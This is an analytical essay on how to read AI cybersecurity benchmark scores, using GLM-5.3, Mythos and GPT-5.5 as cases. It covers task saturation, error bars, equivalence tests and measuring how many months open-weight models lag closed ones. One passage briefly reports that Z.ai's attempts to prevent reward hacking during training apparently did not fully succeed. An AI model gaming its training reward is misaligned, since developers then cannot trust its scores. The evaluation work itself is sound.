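The first two scores appear in depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*. The third comes from the Chinese news site Sina's *OpenAI“抓虫AI”登顶测试榜 能发现漏洞更能一键打补丁* (2026). That score means GLM-5.3's was a record only for open-weight models. Gibson (2026) reports the last score in *TrendAI ranks first on CyberGym Agentic AI Security Benchmark*. It belongs to a specialised system, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

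Saturation can hide a large difference between two models, as an invented example shows. A test has 100 tasks, of which 84 are easy, 4 are hard and 12 are broken, so no model can pass them. Model A solves the easy tasks and one hard one, scoring 85. Model B solves all the easy and hard tasks, scoring 88. On a new test with 100 working tasks as difficult as those four hard ones, A would solve about 25 and B nearly all. Someone who saw only the original scores might still write a headline saying that A has nearly caught up.

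GLM-5.3's results fit this pattern. It scored 30 points higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench but only 7 points higher on CyberGym, where there was less room to improve. Saturation is not the only possible explanation, since Z.ai's training may also have improved exploit development more than reproduction.

Depthfirst, a security company that is developing its own tests, argues that CyberGym's standard level is now saturated. It found that some failures came from the testing software or from descriptions that didn't match the repair. These failures create what it calls a "noisy practical ceiling". Near that ceiling, a difference between scores of 90% and 95% may only reflect tuning to the benchmark.

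There is other evidence of faulty tasks. Wang and colleagues' filter for vague descriptions had a precision of 96% in a human check of 300 tasks. If the other 4% were too vague, the same rate would mean about 60 vague descriptions among all 1,507 tasks. The researchers also found 18 official repairs that had not fully fixed the vulnerability, and replaced those versions with later ones.

Faults in a test can also raise a model's score. For example, an input can pass CyberGym's crash test even if it triggers a different vulnerability from the one described. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, an audit published in November 2026, checks for inconsistent task materials and for accepted inputs that trigger the wrong vulnerability. It covers a single run of one model, so it can't show whether these faults favour one developer's models over another's.

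Broken tasks cannot explain why the leading models score around 84%. TrendAI scored 97%, so at most about 45 tasks could be impossible. GLM-5.3 reached 95.0% in NSFOCUS's harness, so most of the tasks it failed in Z.ai's test were solvable. By contrast, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a general programming benchmark, are broken.

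NSFOCUS's records suggest that progress on CyberGym at this level partly means getting better at triggering the right crash. Of the 75 tasks that GLM-5.3 failed in NSFOCUS's harness, 46 ended with an input that crashed both the old and the repaired version, compared with 69 for GLM-5.2. This drop accounts for the newer model's whole net gain of 21 tasks, since it failed to produce a working input slightly more often than GLM-5.2 did. Some of the wrong crashes may be the fault of the task.

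Other security tests have also become too easy. AISI's estimates suggest that the best models, given enough tokens, can usually complete tasks longer than any in its narrow suite. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026), David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said his company's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks.

### Training for the test and training for the skill

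A developer can also raise a model's CyberGym score by having it practise the skill the benchmark measures, rather than training it on the answers. CyberGym's tasks come from OSS-Fuzz, which has found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities, and the benchmark uses only 1,507 of them. A model that practised on the others would learn to reproduce memory errors, and it could use that skill on programs outside the benchmark.

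According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai used AI agents to build practice environments for the model, and a separate AI grader checked that each task was solvable before scoring the model's work. Z.ai accepted a grader's verdicts only if the grader passed a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. The company also tried to prevent reward hacking during training, but Irregular's later results suggest it did not fully succeed. None of this implies that Z.ai trained on CyberGym's answers. A review of GLM-5.3 by the Chinese outlet Ifeng quotes Z.ai as saying the model's cyber ability had grown faster than the company expected.

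Even legitimate practice makes a benchmark a worse guide to other skills. If a model has had only general training, a high score for reproducing vulnerabilities is some evidence that it is also good at related work, such as exploit development. Targeted practice may raise the score much more than it improves those other skills. This could help explain why GLM-5.3 matches Mythos 5 on CyberGym but not on ExploitBench.

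## Work out whether the difference in scores is larger than chance

Even on a fair test, a small gap between two models' scores can be due to chance. A model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. A benchmark also contains only some of the tasks it could have included, and a different selection would produce slightly different scores. Statistical methods estimate how much scores would vary for these reasons alone.

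### The margin of error on CyberGym

GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. Axios described GLM-5.3 as "beating out" the American models. To check whether the gap could be chance, start with the standard error, which measures how far a score typically falls from the model's true success rate on tasks of this kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives this formula for a test of n pass-or-fail tasks:

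Standard error = √(score × (1 − score) / n)

With 1,507 tasks, the calculation is:

- GLM-5.3: √(0.845 × 0.155 / 1,507) = 0.0093, or 0.93 points
- Mythos 5: √(0.838 × 0.162 / 1,507) = 0.0095, or 0.95 points
- Difference between them: √(0.93² + 0.95²) = 1.33 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the measured difference. If testers repeated the comparison many times with new tasks of the same kind, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. Here the interval is 0.7 ± 2.6 points, or −1.9 to +3.3. It includes zero, so the scores do not show that either model is better.

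Z.ai's table for *GLM-5.3* also lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6% and DeepSeek V4-Pro at 83.3%. All four models are within 1.2 points of each other, but with this method a lead has to be about 2.6 points to be distinguishable from chance.

The calculation treats the 1,507 tasks as a sample from a larger set of similar tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on similar questions in general. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in general accuracy. A claim that two models are equally skilled is about general accuracy, which is harder to measure precisely.

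### Ten runs on a cyber range

Chance matters much more on The Last Ones, because AISI usually runs each model only ten times. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 completed the range in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. The formula above gives GPT-5.5 an interval from −5% to 45%, which includes impossible negative success rates.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that the usual method makes intervals too narrow on small tests. Even with 100 tasks, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also prefers Wilson for pass-or-fail results. For a success rate p in n runs, with z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is:

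(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 2 of 10, the interval is (0.392 ± 0.314) / 1.384, or about 6% to 51%. For 3 of 10, it is about 11% to 60%. Both models could have a true success rate of 15%, or one could succeed several times as often as the other.

AISI later reported 6 of 10 for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview and 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Twice as many completions looks like a clear lead, and Fisher's exact test can check it. The two models completed 9 of their 20 runs. If they were equally likely to succeed, any 9 of the 20 runs could have been the successful ones, and there are 167,960 ways to choose them. In 31,060 of those, Mythos Preview gets six or more completions, and in another 31,060 it gets three or fewer, which is at least as uneven in the other direction. The p-value is the share of outcomes at least as uneven as the real one:

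p = (31,060 + 31,060) / 167,960 = 0.37

Two equally good models would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time. Researchers usually call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05. If a rival completes 3 runs out of 10, a model would need to complete 9 out of 10 to reach that threshold, because completing 8 gives a p-value of 0.07. To have a good chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%, testers would need 40 to 50 runs per model.

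Kimi K3 completed the range once in ten runs, while CAISI lists 6 and 7 completions for the most capable models. Fisher's test gives p-values of 0.057 and 0.020, respectively, so completions alone are only modest evidence that Kimi K3 is behind. Average progress through the 32 steps is more informative because it also counts progress in unfinished runs.

A small test can still show that a difference is larger than chance if the gap is large. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the most capable models achieved it on 20 on average. The Wilson intervals for these success rates are 0–9% and 34–64%. If a single model had succeeded on exactly 20, Fisher's test would give a p-value below one in ten million. The figure of 20 is an average over several models, but even a model with 6 successes would be significantly ahead of one with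 none.

### "No significant difference" does not mean "equal"

A p-value of 0.37 does not show that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview performed equally well. The test failed to find a difference mainly because there were so few runs. If each model had run only once, no result could have been significant, so treating a non-significant result as proof of a match would mean that every pair of models matched. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) makes this objection to claims that compressed models, which are smaller and cheaper to run, perform as well as the originals.

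An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that two models match. It has three steps:

1. Before seeing the results, choose a margin, the largest difference that would not matter.
2. Calculate the confidence interval for the difference between the models.
3. Accept the match only if the whole interval lies inside the margin.

The CyberGym interval runs from −1.9 to +3.3 points. With a margin of 5 points, the whole interval is inside the margin, so the two models are equivalent to within 5 points. With a margin of 2 points, the upper end is outside it, so the test doesn't establish a match, though the models may still be within 2 points of each other. The standard version of the test uses a slightly narrower 90% interval, here −1.5 to +2.9, and leads to the same conclusion for each margin.

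The verdict therefore depends on the margin, and a tester who chose the margin after seeing the scores could pick one that gave the answer they wanted. Five points is also a generous margin on CyberGym, because GLM-5.3 failed 15.5% of the tasks and a model 5 points behind it would fail 20.5%, about a third more.

The Last Ones results are far from showing parity. Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10 runs and the other model completed 2 of 10, so the 95% interval for Mythos Preview's lead runs from about −26 to +44 percentage points. Ten runs per model are too few to establish parity within any useful margin, and they can establish superiority only when the gap is very large.

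Few developers test for equivalence. Singh checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None came with a margin stated in advance or with the task-by-task results behind the claim. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) is an exception from outside security. It set a margin of 5 points and found its system equivalent to GPT-5.2. The comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 passed only with a margin of 7 points, so the paper reported only "near-parity" with that model.

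A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. With enough tasks, testers could detect a gap of a tenth of a point. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, found significant differences between the two languages for four models, but none was larger than 4.8 points, well inside the paper's margin of 10.

### Comparing the models task by task

The calculations so far have treated the two models' results as separate samples, as if each model had attempted different tasks. When both attempt the same tasks, a tester can get a more precise answer by comparing their results task by task. In two invented cases, model A solves 160 of 200 tasks and model B solves 148, but the number of tasks that both models solve differs between the cases.

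| Tasks solved by | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 140 | 120 |
| Only A | 20 | 40 |
| Only B | 8 | 28 |
| Neither | 32 | 12 |

McNemar's test ignores the tasks on which the models had the same result, since those don't favour either. If the models were equally good, each remaining task would be like a coin toss, as likely to go to A as to B. In case 1, A wins 20 of the 28 remaining tasks, and equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven 3.6% of the time. In case 2, A wins 40 of 68, and the corresponding probability is about 18%. A's lead is therefore significant in case 1 but not in case 2, although the scores are the same in both. Treating the two models' results as separate samples would give an interval for A's lead of −2 to +14 points in both cases, and would miss that the lead in case 1 is significant.

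The ExploitGym results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 show how much a task-by-task comparison can narrow the interval on real data. Of the 898 tasks, Mythos Preview solved 157 and GPT-5.5 solved 120. Both solved 91, so Mythos Preview solved 66 that GPT-5.5 did not, and GPT-5.5 solved 29 that Mythos Preview did not. (The lower counts given earlier, 56 and 26, seem to leave out tasks that a third model also solved.) Mythos Preview leads by 4.1 percentage points. Treating the scores as separate samples gives an interval of 0.8 to 7.5 for that lead. Comparing the models task by task narrows the interval to 2.0 to 6.2, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.0002.

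Z.ai's table contains only total scores, so readers can't make the same comparison for GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5. GLM-5.3's lead is about 11 tasks, which would be significant under McNemar's test only if the models disagreed on 25 tasks or fewer. If they disagreed on about 100, with GLM-5.3 alone solving 56 and Mythos 5 alone solving 45, the 90% interval would run from −0.4 to +1.8 points. That fits inside a margin of 2 points, so the task-by-task results would establish a match, which the totals alone could not. If their successes had been unrelated, the models would have disagreed on about 400 tasks.

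Even very similar systems often get different questions right. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 mathematics problems. Their scores were 0.58 points apart, but only one version was right on 17.7% of the problems. Singh also collected 1,707 published comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one test. The two scores were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right.

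### Tasks from the same project

The formula for the standard error assumes that each task gives independent information. But CyberGym takes many of its tasks from the same few projects. Wang and colleagues list 103 from GNU Binutils, a set of programming tools, and 88 from Ghostscript, which processes PDF files. Whether a model learns how Ghostscript reads its input may affect its results on many of those 88 tasks. They then give less information than 88 unrelated tasks would, so the true margin of error is wider than the formula gives.

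The effect depends on how strongly results within a project are correlated, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). For CyberGym's mix of project sizes, the correction is roughly:

Standard error × √(1 + 31.5 × correlation)

The 31.5 comes from squaring the number of tasks in each project, adding up the squares, dividing by 1,507 and subtracting 1. A few large projects therefore account for most of it.

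| Correlation within projects | Standard error of the difference | 90% interval | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 points | −1.5 to +2.9 | Yes |
| 0.05 | 2.1 points | −2.8 to +4.2 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 2.7 points | −3.8 to +5.2 | No |

A weak correlation of 0.1 doubles the standard error, and GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 then no longer pass the easier of the two equivalence tests. Readers can't work out the actual correlation from the published totals. Comparing the models task by task would remove part of the problem, because projects that are hard for both models would no longer affect the difference, though projects that suit one model better than the other still would.

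Corrections of this size are realistic. Miller found that allowing for related questions roughly tripled the standard error on one reading test, where many questions share a passage, but raised it by only 10% on another. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

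ExploitBench is an extreme case because all 41 vulnerabilities come from V8. Its results can show that one model is better at exploiting V8, but no correction can show how far that lead would carry over to other software.

### Choosing the benchmark after seeing the scores

A 5% threshold is meant for a single comparison chosen in advance. Z.ai's table compares GLM-5.3 with other models on 16 benchmarks, and GLM-5.3 has the top score on three of them, including CyberGym. CyberGym is the only one of the table's three cyber benchmarks on which GLM-5.3 leads.

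A weaker model will probably still beat its rival on at least one benchmark in a table of 16. Suppose a model is slightly worse at everything, so that it has a 20% chance of scoring higher on any one benchmark. If the 16 results were independent, it would have a 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or 97%, chance of leading on at least one. Scores on related benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, which lowers that figure, but a writer who looks for a benchmark with the winner they want will often find one.

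Testing many results for significance raises the chance that at least one difference will pass by luck. Two equally good models compared on 16 independent benchmarks have a 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%, chance of at least one "significant" difference at the 0.05 threshold. A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so each p-value must be below 0.05 / 16, or about 0.003. The number of comparisons also grows with the number of models, and the eight models in Z.ai's CyberGym row form 28 pairs. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, tested six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that rankings need both this kind of correction and a question-by-question comparison.

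Z.ai published the comparisons that GLM-5.3 lost as well as those it won. The Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen reported all three cyber results and wrote that GLM-5.3 "had neared" Mythos 5 at identifying vulnerabilities. That wording fits the statistics better than "beating out".

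## Convert scores into a lag in months

In Z.ai's table, GLM-5.3 scores about 24 points below Mythos 5 on ExploitBench. Few readers could tell from that number whether Z.ai is close to catching up. Analysts often convert scores into time and report that one model is, say, six months behind another. Governments and companies can plan around a figure in months, but the figure depends on choices that headlines leave out.

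### Why the lag can shrink while the score gap grows

The score gap is the difference between two models' results on the same test at the same date. The lag is how many months earlier the best models reached the follower's current score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures it from the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least as high as the follower to the follower's release date. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index of AI ability, 9 points below Fable 5, the best closed model at the time. Its lag was 3.4 months, the time since OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached the same level.

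If F(t) is the frontier's score in month t, the two measures are related like this:

Score gap = F(t) − F(t − lag)

The score gap is the progress the frontier made during the lag, so the same lag produces a larger gap when the frontier is moving faster. The next table shows an invented leader and follower in three periods, on a scale with no upper limit. Each period is long enough that the leader's pace stays constant throughout the lag.

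| Period | Leader's pace | Lag | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 points a month | 8 months | 16 points |
| Second | 5 points a month | 5 months | 25 points |
| Third | 1 point a month | 10 months | 10 points |

Between the first and second periods, the follower cuts its lag by three months but falls 9 points further behind. In the third period, the leader slows down, and the follower gets closer in points but falls further behind in time. A saturated test can have a similar effect. Two analysts could therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about whether the gap between the same models is narrowing, depending on whether they measure it in points or months.

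A score gap also has no fixed value in months. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index. The average score gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart.

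### AISI: find the closed model that performs alike

AISI's July 2026 study uses the simplest of the three main methods:

1. Choose the open-weight models most likely to lead at cyber tasks when they came out. AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.
2. Run them on the same narrow tasks and cyber ranges as earlier closed models, with the same limits. On the narrow tasks, each model had five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt.
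3. Find the leading closed model with the most similar results.
4. Count the months between the two release dates.

On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty. The newsletter Import AI (2026) puts the time between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 at 4.3 months. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. These results give the published lag of 4 to 7 months. The earlier range of 6 to 10 months came from AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

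The published range of 4 to 7 months does not cover DeepSeek V4-Pro's result on The Last Ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on that test than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it came out, so DeepSeek's lag there was more than seven months. The range fits GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models, on both kinds of test, but fits DeepSeek V4-Pro only on the narrow tasks.

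The method's main strength is that one organisation ran all the models under similar conditions. But the lag depends on someone's judgment of which results count as similar. Import AI placed DeepSeek V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on the narrow tasks, which would make its lag between five and about eight months. AISI also gives no margin of error for the lag, and it has not published the 2025 results behind the claim that the lag has shrunk.

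The choice of matching rule affects the lag most after a large jump in scores. Suppose the best closed model scores 50 in February, a new one scores 80 in April, and an open-weight model scores 52 in June. Matching the open-weight model to the closest score, February's 50, gives a lag of four months. Under yaroslavvb's rule the lag is two months, because the first closed model to score at least 52 was April's.

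### CAISI: put every model on one scale

CAISI uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. From a table of right and wrong answers, it estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is. It can then compare students who answered different questions. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. Its formula for the chance that a model solves a task is:

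p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance. CAISI's charts stretch the scale so that 400 points mean a tenfold increase in the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On that scale, the formula becomes:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − capability) / 400))

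If one model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model that scores 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 on the same task, or a 91% chance.

In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five subjects: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It kept the harness and token limits comparable and gave each subject equal weight. The last column of the table shows the results of applying the formula to the published points.

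| Model | Capability, with 95% interval | Chance on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,260 ± 28 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | 43% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, so CAISI put the lag at about eight months.

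The frontier score also rose unevenly. It took about six months to rise 199 points from GPT-5's level to Opus 4.6's, but only about two to rise another 261 points to GPT-5.5's. If DeepSeek had matched Opus 4.6 that April, its lag would have fallen by three quarters, from eight months to about two, while its score gap would have fallen by less than half, from 460 points to 261.

For its July assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI fitted a separate scale for cyber tasks. The scale combines models' results on ExploitBench, CTF-Archive-Diamond (a set of 285 hard capture-the-flag challenges), and two older benchmarks. GLM-5.2 scored close to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. This agrees with AISI's result on its narrow tasks. CAISI placed GLM-5.2's overall capability near that of GPT-5.2, about six months behind.

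A single capability number works well only if models that are better at one kind of task are also better at the others. The two leading models in CAISI's own cyber results break this pattern, so no single number can rank them correctly on both of the following tests. GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of the capture-the-flag challenges and Mythos Preview solved 65.6%, but on ExploitBench Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%.

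Outsiders also cannot check all of CAISI's evidence, because two of the nine benchmarks in the DeepSeek evaluation are not public. One is PortBench, CAISI's own test of rewriting programs in another language, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Because CAISI has a stake in the result, a sceptic could suspect it of choosing tests that make Chinese models look weak. CAISI states that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not select any based on results. Readers who trust that statement can dismiss the suspicion about selection, but they still cannot check the private benchmarks for faulty tasks. CAISI also promised to publish a detailed description of PortBench.

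A public test also supports the result. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 32% and Opus 4.6 scored 46%. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests may exaggerate the gap if testers use outside companies that run the open models poorly. This is unlikely to explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro itself with the developer's recommended settings and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores.

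The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported the evaluation's result as a sign that Chinese models were falling further behind. An eight-month lag measured at one date cannot show that the lag is growing, and CAISI wrote that the US frontier "tends to lead" by roughly that much.

### Epoch AI: combine published benchmark scores

CAISI and AISI run their own tests. Epoch AI built its cyber index mostly from scores that others had published, in four steps:

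1. Collect results from about fifteen cyber benchmarks. They include CyberGym, ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's narrow tasks and ranges, OpenAI's internal ranges and a Microsoft test of defensive work.
2. Convert each result to a percentage of the highest score that a perfect model could get.
3. Combine the percentages into one capability scale, using a modified version of the method behind Epoch AI's general index.
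4. Compare each model's position with the dates on which earlier models reached the same level.

The second step corrects for impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers told Epoch AI that an attacker could fully exploit perhaps 60–70% of its 898 vulnerabilities with the defences off. Epoch AI set the maximum score at 65%, or about 584 tasks. Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17% of all the tasks but 27% of those estimated to be possible. Epoch AI found that any maximum of 50% or more gave similar results. For CyberGym, it set the maximum at 95% because some descriptions were too vague, though it suspected even this was too high.

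In June, the index put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025. If the frontier had followed that trend, it would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November. The 90% confidence interval ran from 3 to 13 months, so the estimate in months was rough even with fifteen benchmarks.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a later analysis by Barry for Epoch AI, found that the highest-placed open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored where the closed frontier had stood 6 to 7 months earlier. The June interval was wide, so the true lag could well fall outside that range. The figure is also not fully independent of AISI's estimate, because the index includes AISI's tests.

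Lyptus Research, which studies the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete, separately estimated from 291 tasks that open models were about 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

### Why the estimates differ

Published estimates of the lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro alone range from about two to eight months. The company's technical paper put the model roughly 3 to 6 months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI thought DeepSeek's published scores would imply an even shorter lag.

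| Estimate | Basis | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's scores | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek | Its technical paper | 3–6 months |
| AISI | 70 narrow cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | The Last Ones | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five subjects | About 8 months |

The model and its release date are the same in every row, so most of the spread must come from the choice of tests and the rule for matching. Developers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their models do well. Long tasks can also give a different result from short ones, as they did for both open-weight models that AISI tested.

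An estimate based on one benchmark is especially uncertain. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, Opus 4.6 solved 46% of the challenges and the later Opus 4.8 solved 48%, with a 95% margin of about 6 points either way for Opus 4.8. A follower that scored 47% could be level with either model, even though Anthropic released them months apart. CAISI's April evaluation used only this benchmark to place DeepSeek V4 Pro in cyber. CAISI ran only some of the challenges and estimated the score for the full set from the fitted scale.

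The lag also depends on the date it is measured. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro on a general index as 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days on 3 December, although neither its score nor the date of the matching Claude model had changed. Until a better open-weight model comes out, the lag grows by one day every day, so a model's lag is shortest at its release.

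Release dates are also a poor guide to when a laboratory first had a model. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If the leader used its model internally for three months before release and the follower for one, the lag between the laboratories would be two months longer than the release dates imply. The follower's model can also have more than one release date. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, but people could not download it until November. To compare laboratories, an analyst would ideally use the dates when each first had its model working. To estimate how long defenders have before anyone can run a model without safeguards, the right date is when its weights became available to download.

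Analysts also disagree about whether restricted models count. Suppose a restricted model reaches some level in April, a generally available one in August and an open-weight one in November. The lag is seven months if restricted models count and three if they don't. This choice did not affect AISI's July estimate or CAISI's, because the closed models they matched were all generally available. It matters more once open-weight models reach the level of Mythos.

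Some estimates compare open models with closed ones, while others compare Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons can give different lags because American companies also release open-weight models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones on its general index by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In Raschka's analysis, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier in December, nearly twice as far behind as the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro.

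### The lag behind a new leap

Analysts can measure a lag only for a level that some follower has reached. When AISI published its study in July, Mythos Preview had been out for more than three months, and none of the open-weight models AISI had tested matched it. The lag behind Mythos Preview was therefore more than three months, with no known upper limit. Moonshot AI later released the weights of Kimi K3, which did not match the leaders either. According to NIST, it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months is how long open-weight models took to match the best closed models of the previous November and February.

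An average lag that leaves out levels the follower has not yet reached will be too short, because shorter lags end sooner. Suppose a leader reaches level A in January, level B in March and level C in June. A follower reaches A in June and B in July, but has not reached C by December. The two completed lags are five and four months, so their average is 4.5 months. But the follower is already six months behind on C, so the average over all three levels will be at least 5 months, and more if the follower does not reach C in December.

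In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, on three new cyber ranges with stronger defences than the earlier ones. Its weights came out almost five months after Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is modestly better than Mythos Preview, so on this kind of task open-weight models took at most seven months to reach Mythos Preview's level. They may have got there sooner. In September, Anthropic's own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), had already concluded that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits by itself.

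AISI judged that the gap had "broadly held" since July. The spring leap therefore does not seem to have lengthened the lag much, although nobody could have known that in July. OpenAI's Astra models had already completed AISI's hardest range, but neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 did, so the lag behind the Astra models on that range again has only a lower limit.

### Did the difference in ability shrink too?

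A shorter lag does not necessarily mean a smaller difference in what the models can do. AISI's time horizon estimates allow a rough check. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. With 2.5 million tokens per task, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the frontier's time horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. If the frontier grows steadily, its tasks are longer than the follower's by this factor:

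Ratio of task lengths = 2^(lag / doubling time)

A lag of 6 months with a doubling time of 8 months gives a factor of 2^(6/8), or about 1.7. The table shows the results for both of AISI's lag estimates.

| Open-weight models | Lag | Doubling time | Ratio of task lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released January–September 2025 | 6–10 months | 8 months | 1.7–2.4 |
| Tested for the July 2026 study | 4–7 months | 4.7 months | 1.8–2.8 |

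On these figures, the lag fell by about a third, but in both periods the closed frontier could complete tasks roughly twice as long as open-weight models could. Lyptus Research estimated that time horizons had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024 and that open models were 5.7 months behind, which also makes the frontier's tasks twice as long.

One assumption behind the calculation is that the lag and the doubling time apply to the same kind of task. AISI's doubling times come from its narrow tasks, but the seven-month lag comes from The Last Ones. The narrow tasks gave lags of four and five months, which would make the 2026 ratio 1.8 to 2.1.

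The calculation also assumes steady growth. AISI found that leaving out any single model moved the 4.7-month estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which would widen the 2026 ratio to between 1.7 and 3.3. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, so the best closed models were probably further ahead of GLM-5.2 in task length when it came out in June than the table suggests. AISI could not measure how much further, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of its longest tasks.

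The token limit may also hide part of the gap between the best closed models and the open-weight models, if the closed models gain more from extra tokens. In Lyptus Research's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget went from two million to ten million tokens.

The conclusion depends most on using the 8-month doubling time for 2025. AISI's February estimate covers the period since late 2024, so it may describe the 2025 releases better than the November estimate. With a doubling time of 4.7 months throughout, the 2025 lag of 6 to 10 months would mean tasks 2.4 to 4.4 times as long, and the difference in task length would have shrunk along with the lag. Measuring the open-weight models' time horizons in the same way in both years would show which account is right.

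## Apply the checks to two American labs: GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*. Twenty-three days later, AISI published its evaluation of GPT-5.5, and Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) reported the same day that AISI had found the model comparable to Mythos at identifying security vulnerabilities. Axios concluded that defenders were losing their promised head start faster than expected.

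### AISI's results

| Model | Expert-level tasks | The Last Ones completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10 runs |
| Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 3 of 10 runs |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 0 of 10 runs |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | – |

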